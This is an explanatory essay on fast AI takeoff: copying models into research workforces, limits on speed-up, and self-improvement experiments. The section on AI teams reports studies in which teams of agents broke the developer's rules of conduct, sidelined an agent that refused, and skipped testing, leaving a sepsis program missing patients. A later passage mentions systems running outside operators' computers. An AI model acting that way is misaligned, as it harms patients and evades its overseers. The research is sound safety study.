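# Fast takeoff from AGI to superintelligence: copying, self-improvement and successor-building

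## What a fast takeoff is

A takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches humans at intellectual work to AI that far exceeds them. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who suggested around 1960 that machines able to design machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide public in 2014. Researchers disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is, and some philosophers think the case for one is weak. The length of a takeoff matters because it limits what people could do during it, such as testing the systems, passing laws or calling a halt.

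Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI more capable than large organisations of human experts across almost all such work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives more concrete definitions. Its AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010, because with better tools they might first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem.

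The gap between those two definitions is very wide. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work, so a takeoff in this sense begins near the abilities of one ordinary person and ends beyond those of a whole research field. A system that equalled human experts at everything, without surpassing them, would still fall between the two.

People might also disagree about when a takeoff began, because AI abilities are so uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. The recent feats they list include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But they also say that today's models do poorly at robust planning and at learning continually while in use.

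### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already held that once people set a good enough machine to designing a better one, an explosion would "clearly occur". The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it is only a few sentences long:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
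2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the earlier steps. As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it relies on a repetition that Good left implicit, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. A single round of improvement would not be an explosion, and even a hundred rounds might not be one if the gains shrink along the way.

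Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a formal induction and showed that it depends on an unstated assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each machine can make a successor that is better by a step of the same size, and enough steps lead to superintelligence. In Chalmers's example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Improvement then never stops, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that most AI systems so far have followed this pattern, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty afterwards.

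Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was slight. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design skill. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

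The reply seems right, but it only removes a reason for believing the thesis. Whether returns to AI research shrink fast enough to prevent an explosion is an empirical question, which later researchers have tried to answer. The research group Forethought has built a mathematical model of the step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and says that returns high enough for an explosion are plausible.

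Good's passage gives no durations, so an explosion that took sixty years would fit his wording. Chalmers did put a time on the steps after human-level AI. He chose "within decades" as the cautious reading, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the last step. Good also went from saying what a machine *could* design to saying what *would* happen. Chalmers fixed this by adding the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of inclination to go on, and active prevention. His version therefore allows that people could stop the process if they had enough time.

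### Bostrom's speeds, and his ratio

Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely of the three, but he didn't rule it out.

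People now use the term more loosely. Some stay close to Bostrom's meaning; the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, describes a takeoff of days or even hours. The forum LessWrong defines a "hard" takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and Genewein and colleagues contrast explosive change over months with slow shifts over decades. If the limit is about a year, a nine-month takeoff counts as fast, although Bostrom would have called it moderate. Some apparent disagreements about "fast takeoff" are probably just differences in how people use the term.

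Bostrom's equation for reasoning about which speed to expect sets the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for one more unit of improvement.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the denominator, the effort needed for each improvement. A human-level system has a score of 100. Researchers put in 10 units of effort a month and each extra point takes one unit, so the score rises by 10 points a month. Then the AI takes over the research, and effort grows in proportion to the score, so that at 200 it supplies 20 units a month. How fast the score rises from there depends on whether each extra point still takes one unit of effort, or takes more or less.

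| Cost of the next point as the score rises | Time to reach 200 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the score | 10 months | 7½ years |
| Stays the same | 7 months | 23 months |
| Falls in inverse proportion to the score | 5 months | 9 months |

If each further point takes less effort than the last, growth is hyperbolic and the score approaches infinity as the tenth month nears, though nobody expects a real system to follow that curve to the end. If each point takes the same effort, growth is exponential. If each point takes more effort, the score rises in a straight line. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, thinks this last case quite plausible, since a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for the rest.

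Bostrom's own illustration assumed that each unit of added intelligence takes less effort as a system becomes more intelligent. As Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom supported the assumption by arguing that if computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, each unit of added capacity must have taken less and less effort. Thorstad answers that the effort rose greatly. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by adding labour and money. He also doubts that transistor counts measure intelligence at all, since the number on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. These objections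 seriously weaken the hardware evidence for Bostrom's assumption, but they settle less about AI software, which has its own record.

The example also assumes that the AI does all the research. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Well before crossover, the feedback can be tiny even if the system is very useful to its makers. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

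What people could do about a takeoff depends on the response window, which is the time between the first clear sign that AI progress is speeding up and the point after which people could no longer correct or stop it. The window may be longer or shorter than the takeoff itself. It could open before AGI, if the signs came early, and it could close well before superintelligence, if the systems had by then become too capable or too widely embedded to switch off. Waiting for proof is especially risky when growth is hyperbolic. In the falling-cost row, a government that acted only after seeing the score double would have used up five of the nine months before the system reached ten times its starting score. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that decisions would come due on a much shorter timescale than human institutions are built for, with no time for slow trial and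 error.

### How a model is made and run, and the routes to a takeoff

Good and Bostrom wrote about intelligence in the abstract, but a takeoff from present-day AI would have to work through its particular parts. A leading model is a neural network, essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the program turns an input into an output. To train the model, developers first have it predict text from an enormous body of human writing, adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. They then train it further on following instructions and on tasks where success earns a reward. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have recently begun to use as much computation as the first, or more. When training ends, the parameters are frozen. Running the finished model is called inference, and using more computation on a single problem, for instance by letting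 the model reason at length before it answers, often gives a better result. A scaffold is a program around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions, so that the model can search files or write and test code as well as produce text. Researchers distinguish training compute, the computation used to make a model, from inference compute, the computation used to run it. They also track algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given level of ability requires less computation. *From AGI to ASI* cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency in training improves by a factor of three to six each year.

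Each of the main routes to a fast takeoff acts on some part of this arrangement:

- **More workers.** Once a model exists, its owner can run many copies of it at once, which takes inference compute and no further training.
- **A better worker.** An AI system can improve its own scaffold, its code or the way it trains.
- **A new and better worker.** AI systems can do the research that produces their successor, a different model with its own training run.
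- **Better machines to run on.** AI can help to design chips and build the factories that make them, which adds to the computation available for everything else.

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. Ord uses the term both for a system that edits its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system, and he includes cases where people still do nearly all the work.

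Genewein and colleagues use a different division, with four pathways to superintelligence: scaling compute, models and data; shifts to fundamentally new algorithms; recursive improvement; and the emergence of superintelligence from large groups of cooperating AGIs. A workforce of copies fits mostly under the group pathway. Chips fit mostly under scaling, though the authors also count AI-designed chips as recursive improvement. New algorithms might come from human researchers or from an AI working on its successor. In their account, the pathways can run in parallel and strengthen one another. Only scaling has a historical record to extrapolate from, so forecasts for the other three have much weaker support.

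The routes would also leave people different amounts of time to react. An owner with spare chips can start copies of a finished model whenever there is work for them, with no new training run for an outsider to notice. In the hardware-driven "speed explosion" that Chalmers describes, AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. Because the designers run on the faster computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so an infinite series of doublings fits into four years. But each generation of chips has to be manufactured, and Genewein and colleagues expect such physical work to slow the loop.

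## Copying one AI into a workforce of millions

Copying is the route to a fast takeoff that needs the least new work. Training a leading model takes months and a huge amount of computation, but the result is a file that its owner can load onto as many machines as will hold it. A good human researcher, by contrast, takes decades to train, and the next one has to start from the beginning.

Genewein and colleagues note that a copy can include an AI system's memory as well as its parameters. Suppose a system has spent a week learning how a large program works. Its owner could save it at that point, start a hundred copies with the same week of experience, and halt them when the job is finished.

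Today's models run with frozen parameters, so a copy keeps nothing it learns at work unless it leaves notes for the others or the developer trains the model again. But the developer needs to do that training only once, because every copy can then use the result. Genewein and colleagues think identical copies could also pool the adjustments that training makes to their parameters by averaging them across the whole group. They add that a record of another agent's decisions can be a poor substitute for making those decisions, so pooled experience may be less useful than one would expect from its volume.

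### How many workers one company could run

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how large such a workforce could be. Their co-authors include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. The sum uses tokens, the words and pieces of words in which language models read and write. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors take as one researcher's working day. So:

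10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The daily output figure is probably about right. In October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, OpenAI announced that its service for software developers alone was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or nearly 9 trillion a day. OpenAI's count may include text the models read, which takes less computation than text they write.

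The number of tokens in a day's research is much less certain. Denain, Ho and Sevilla had made a similar estimate in October 2025, in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They started from about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI's computers could do the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. An older method, which divides a company's computation by the estimated computation of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers.

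All these figures are for the same chips. They vary with the definition of a day's work, and better data about OpenAI would hardly narrow the range. Differing definitions also explain most of the gap between the two headline numbers. A worker in Epoch AI's median estimate uses about 2.7 million tokens a day, five times as many as a researcher in the later estimate.

Neither estimate means that OpenAI could now replace millions of people. Epoch AI counts workers only for tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues describe a future AI that does research at expert level, and they assume that it needs no more computation to run than today's models. If it needed a hundred times as much for a day's work, their central estimate would fall to 200,000 workers, and at a thousand times it would fall to 20,000. Even 20,000 copies would outnumber a company's human researchers, though neither figure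 is in the millions.

Recent prices give some support to both sides. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as the company's previous model. But Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in the firm's coding tests, and it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on those tests at about 60% of the cost. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, since they also depend on competition and profit.

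Genewein and colleagues accept that more advanced AI might need much more computation, but they estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI that began at a hundred times today's running costs would reach today's level in a little over three years. An expensive first AGI would therefore delay the workforce of millions, and copying alone might be too slow for a fast takeoff unless the AI itself found ways to cut those costs sooner.

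After the workforce first appears, it also grows as AI becomes cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor", whereas a more capable model that is no cheaper to run adds no workers. Chan and colleagues cite findings that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because of better chips. If the whole fall carried over to the workforce, the number of AI researchers would grow 100-fold in eight months to two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow as much.

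### Running faster as well as running more

An owner with spare computation can run more copies or run each copy faster. Human thought, at 240,000 tokens in eight hours, runs at about 8 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 52 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 79, which is six to ten times as fast as human thought. Small models can be much faster still. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists one, Mercury 2, at 1,075.

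Models can also run 24 hours a day. At 52 tokens a second, one copy of Astra would write about 4.5 million tokens a day, or nine researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' measure. At that rate, about 2.2 million copies could do the work of their 20 million researchers.

Token speed probably overstates the advantage, because models often need more words than people do to reach the same result. At 52 tokens a second, a model that used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on those hour-long software tasks would take between half an hour and more than five hours on each. Astra uses fewer tokens, so it should be faster.

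### Why a million copies do not make progress a million times faster

Some steps in research have to wait for others. Nobody can analyse an experiment before running it, or sensibly choose the next experiment before analysing the last. Computer scientists describe the effect with a formula called Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied to science. If a fraction f of the work goes S times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

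1 / (1 − f + f/S)

However large S becomes, this can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 weeks. Copies of an AI can divide 95 weeks of the work among themselves, but the other five weeks consist of steps that must be done in order.

| Copies at work | Weeks to finish | Times faster than one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 7 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 5.01 | 20 |
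| 1,000,000 | 5.00 | 20 |

The first hundred copies cut the project from nearly two years to six weeks, and the next 999,900 save less than another week. An AI company that already has a hundred people on such a project would start in the third row, so it would gain less from more copies than from faster ones. If half of the remaining five weeks is spent thinking and the other half waiting for experiments, copies that run six times as fast as people would finish in just under three weeks.

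The weak point of this example is its assumption that the five weeks are fixed. Duraisamy similarly calls his own analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks won't change. Better tools might let researchers do in parallel what they now do in sequence. A company with a million copies could also start thousands of other projects, if there were thousands worth doing and the copies didn't all choose the same ones.

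This kind of duplication is a large loss in itself. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with manufacturing. A manufacturer that doubles everything it uses can at least make twice as many goods, but if a laboratory doubles its staff and both halves write the same paper, the second paper is worth almost nothing.

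Economists usually allow for this by assuming that the rate of progress rises with some power of the number of researchers. Forethought uses a power of three quarters for the whole economy. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and increasing it a millionfold makes progress about 32,000 times as fast. The power might fall as the workforce grows, because researchers would take the easily divided tasks first.

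For AI research itself, the historical estimates are surprisingly favourable. The averages that Chan and colleagues use imply a power of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. But they warn that computing power grew over the same years, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from more chips. A workforce that multiplied while the number of chips stayed the same would probably speed up research less than these estimates imply.

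Trammell objects that all such formulas allow any rate of progress, given enough researchers. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because they would have to find improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. The amount of useful research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once.

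In Trammell's model, automated research still leads to an explosion on the usual schedule if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it climb indefinitely.

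Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since a new copy needs no education or settling in and can share code and experiment logs with the rest. That could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But he gives no figure for the ceiling on that number, which could be ten thousand copies or ten million, and he writes that hardly anyone has studied it. One experiment he suggests is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see at what size they mostly repeat one another's work.

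Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, so if the original misses an idea, a million copies will probably miss it too. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies would also benefit less than people do from reviewing one another's work, because the reviewer is prone to the same errors as the author. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of present systems but expects it to ease, since developers can retrain copies to differ from one another far more than members of a human team do.

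### Whether the copies together would be a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues argue that a large enough group of AGIs could amount to a superintelligence even if no single member surpassed a human. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each sped up by orders of magnitude, and find it hard to argue that such a group would not be superintelligent. They compare the group to human organisations such as research institutes, which can solve problems that no single scholar could.

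The copies might organise themselves through a market, buying and selling one another's services, or work under central direction. Central direction could suit AI better than it suits people. A large company needs layers of managers partly because its chief executive can't talk to every employee, but an AI chief executive might be able to.

On headcount alone, 20 million AI researchers would easily meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, doing the 200,000 years of work it implies in under four days. But the human experts' ten years of research would include long chains of steps that have to be done in sequence, and the copies would have to complete them in about one year. The copies may also lack the ability, since an AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it is about as able as an average person. Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre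 researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of identical models would gain from working together. Human groups benefit from specialisation as well as numbers, but the specialists in today's AI groups are often one general model given different instructions. These groups gain mostly from doing many things at once. The argument is therefore strongest for problems that can be split into parts, such as searching a huge body of code for security flaws, and weakest where progress depends on an idea that none of the copies has.

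### Teams that check less than a single agent

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have begun to test how teams of copies behave. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. The teams did better on the business goals but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less closely. Agents given a narrow part of the job overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole job. When an agent refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing that agent and continued the work.

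*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause. In one experiment, either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight programmers had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

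Teams usually accepted more missed cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Those that did discover the problem were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

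The size of the gap was hard to predict, and it did not always grow with ability. On the sepsis task, it was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two weaker ones. But when the agents had to build a news recommender without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and a lack of checking explained the gaps less well.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues had the most success when they made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any agent's code, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This is easy to do with nine agents, but nobody knows whether it would work with a million. The experiments also used only Anthropic's models, on tasks with a built-in conflict between safety and cost. Even so, the results are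 a good reason to doubt that a developer who has tested one copy knows how a workforce of copies will behave.

### How suddenly the workforce could appear

The copies would need no new chips. A company that had just finished an expert-level model could move computing capacity from its customers to its own research, probably within days or weeks, and outsiders might notice only that its services had become slower or more expensive. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over much of a company's research without outsiders seeing it, because companies first use such systems internally. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI has taken over and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They also warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, where they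 would be hard to contain.

A government that waited for evidence of millions of AI researchers would therefore learn of them after they had started work. The time left to respond would then depend largely on the steps that can't be split among copies, like the five weeks in the example. People might have months if those steps are mostly experiments and training runs, but if they are mostly thinking, faster chips and models will shorten them too. Testing the model before the copying starts, when a single copy is approaching the level of an expert, could give an earlier warning.

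## AI systems that improve their own code and training

A workforce of copies is limited by the quality of the model they share. If that model could improve itself, every copy would get better at once. In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite its own source code. Each rewrite would make it a better programmer and so improve the next rewrite. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's work that year.

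A trained neural network does not fit this picture well. A language model's source code is fairly short, and most of it describes how to multiply large tables of numbers. The model's abilities lie in those numbers, which are called parameters. Nobody wrote them by hand, researchers can rarely tell what a given one does, and the model has no special insight into them either. The model can edit the code around its parameters, but if it replaced a main component of the network with a different design, the old parameters would no longer fit and the network would probably need retraining. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this kind of redesign "hard" self-improvement. In the "easy" kind, AIs working as researchers build other, better AIs.

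### What today's systems can change

Short of redesigning itself, an AI system can work on several parts of what makes it run:

| Part | What a change involves | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Editing the program around the model | Seconds to write, hours to test |
| Parameters | Training the model further on new examples or tasks | Hours for a small model |
| Training code | Changing how developers train the next model | Months, if the change needs a full training run |
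| Low-level programs | Rewriting the code that does the network's arithmetic on chips | Days to find, months to reach the next model |

Ord puts the time to write a new scaffold at seconds and the time for a full training run at months. Testing the scaffold takes far longer than writing it, because the system has to attempt many tasks before anyone can tell whether it has improved.

### AlphaEvolve: faster arithmetic for the next model

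AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by a process like selective breeding (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). People supply a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and a database stores the results. Later prompts include programs from the database, so the models can build on earlier versions. When the researchers instead gave the models the same starting program every time, the results on two mathematical problems were clearly worse.

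The researchers used AlphaEvolve on a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies the large tables of numbers used in training Gemini. It cuts the tables into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the tables and the details of the chip. Google's engineers had written rules for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve looked for better rules by timing candidates on real chips. It used half of the table shapes the researchers had collected, and they kept the other half for a final check. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had needed several months.

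A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the whole training run, the kernel must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the run's time. By Amdahl's law, even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved little more than 5%.

Gemini models had therefore helped to train their own successors, but the feedback was weak. The next model would arrive slightly sooner but would be no better at writing kernels. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that they take months to feed back into a better AlphaEvolve. If each round cut training time by a further 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, or 17 years at four rounds a year. Google could shorten this by working on many programs at once, but the later savings would probably be harder to find.

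Some other gains have been much larger. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's update on the system, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code was presumably less well tuned than Google's, which left more room for improvement. AI agents can also beat very good expert work. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent took a slow kernel for attention, one of the main operations in a language model, and rewrote it for Nvidia's Hopper chips. The new kernel was faster than Nvidia's own library in 111 of 145 settings.

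But a chip has a maximum speed. *AutoKernel* (2026) notes that one human-written attention kernel already reaches 85% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, so a perfect kernel doing the same arithmetic would be only about 18% faster. Going beyond that would take a method that needs less arithmetic, and finding one is a different kind of research problem.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a scaffold that edits itself

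The closest thing to a working seed AI is probably the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold. Its name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and test changes instead.

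They began with one simple coding agent. It consisted of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose parameters stayed fixed throughout, and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
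3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt 200.
5. If it works, it joins the archive and can become a parent itself.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two agents in progress at a time, so each new agent took about eight hours.

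The changes let agents view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and replace a single passage without rewriting the rest. The agents also began to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, even as its descendants improved. This version made early gains that quickly tapered off. The agents that had improved themselves were evidently better at making further improvements, which is the best evidence in any of these experiments that the feedback is real. This doesn't show acceleration, since feedback can sustain progress without speeding it up. The full system had not clearly stopped improving after 80 rounds, and the researchers leave open whether a longer run would have helped. Its best agent performed about as well as the best human-built open-source scaffold, but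 not as well as the leading private ones.

The same scaffold was worth very different amounts to different models. Zhang and colleagues took the best one from the SWE-bench run and gave it to two models that had played no part in designing it:

| Model | SWE-bench score, original scaffold | SWE-bench score, evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
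| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

With the original scaffold, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one, but it gained 40 points from the evolved scaffold. So a poor scaffold can hide most of what a model can do. The table also suggests that the model limits how much a scaffold can add, since o3-mini gained only 10 points from the same scaffold.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that chose parents and managed the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and reports gains on several kinds of task. This is closer to Yudkowsky's idea, although the system still works by editing code around a trained model.

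### Agents that train models

To go further, an AI system would have to change a model's parameters. Ord mentions an early example from 2026, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used AI to run experiments that improved an AI system step by step. Such loops usually work by trial and error. In *AutoKernel*, for example, an agent edits a program, a benchmark checks that its output is still correct and measures its speed, and the system keeps the change or reverts it.

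*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set agents a broader task. Each agent received a small language model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours and a single H100 chip to train the model for one test, in a subject such as mathematics, programming or medical advice. The researchers provided no training data or suggested method. They used four small models and seven tests.

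In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma model to write short programs, which Gemma could not do at all at the start. The agent collected 203,178 training examples, which was far too many, and lost nearly six hours before training timed out. It cut the number to 20,000, trained again, and found a missing file that had stopped the test from running. Gemma then solved 29% of the problems, and 37% after one more round of training. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

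Across all the tests, the untrained models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%. In a later version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reached 27.9%.

Part of the improvement was easy because the untrained models often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1% without any training. Agents did beat the developers on some narrow targets. One agent trained Gemma to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version, but Google had trained its version for many purposes, while the agent trained only for that test.

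Some agents' gains also levelled off within the ten hours. After one hour, agents had reached about 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the end. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Nearly all agents used the standard method of training on example answers and spent their time adjusting the data and settings.

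On PostTrainBench, newer models raised scores much more than extra hours did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% early in 2026. This rapid progress came from Anthropic's releases, not from the agents' work in the experiment. The agents were training small models that would not replace them, so the benchmark measures only one step of a self-improvement loop.

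### Why a scaffold loop should run out of gains

In all of these experiments, AI helped to improve AI. Whether they count as recursive self-improvement depends partly on the definition. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use the term for any such feedback and others only for strong feedback. A fast takeoff needs strong feedback, in which each round of improvement makes the next one substantially more productive.

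Ord expects that if an agent repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold while the model inside stayed the same, it would improve somewhat and then very little more. Each round could be extremely short, but the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at AI research.

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems with its first scaffold and could solve 60% with a perfect one. If each round of improvement closes half of the remaining gap, the score rises to 40%, 50%, 55% and then 57.5%. At eight hours a round, this takes 32 hours. With one-minute rounds, the system would reach the same score in four minutes, but further rounds would still leave it below 60%. Only a better model, or some new way of using the old one, would raise that limit.

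The 2026 results mostly fit this argument, but they also show that scaffolds matter a great deal. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one. But when two models used the same scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 7.4%, slightly below the untrained models. Many of Qwen's runs ended early with no usable model to submit. A good scaffold seems to help a model use its existing abilities but doesn't seem to add missing ones.

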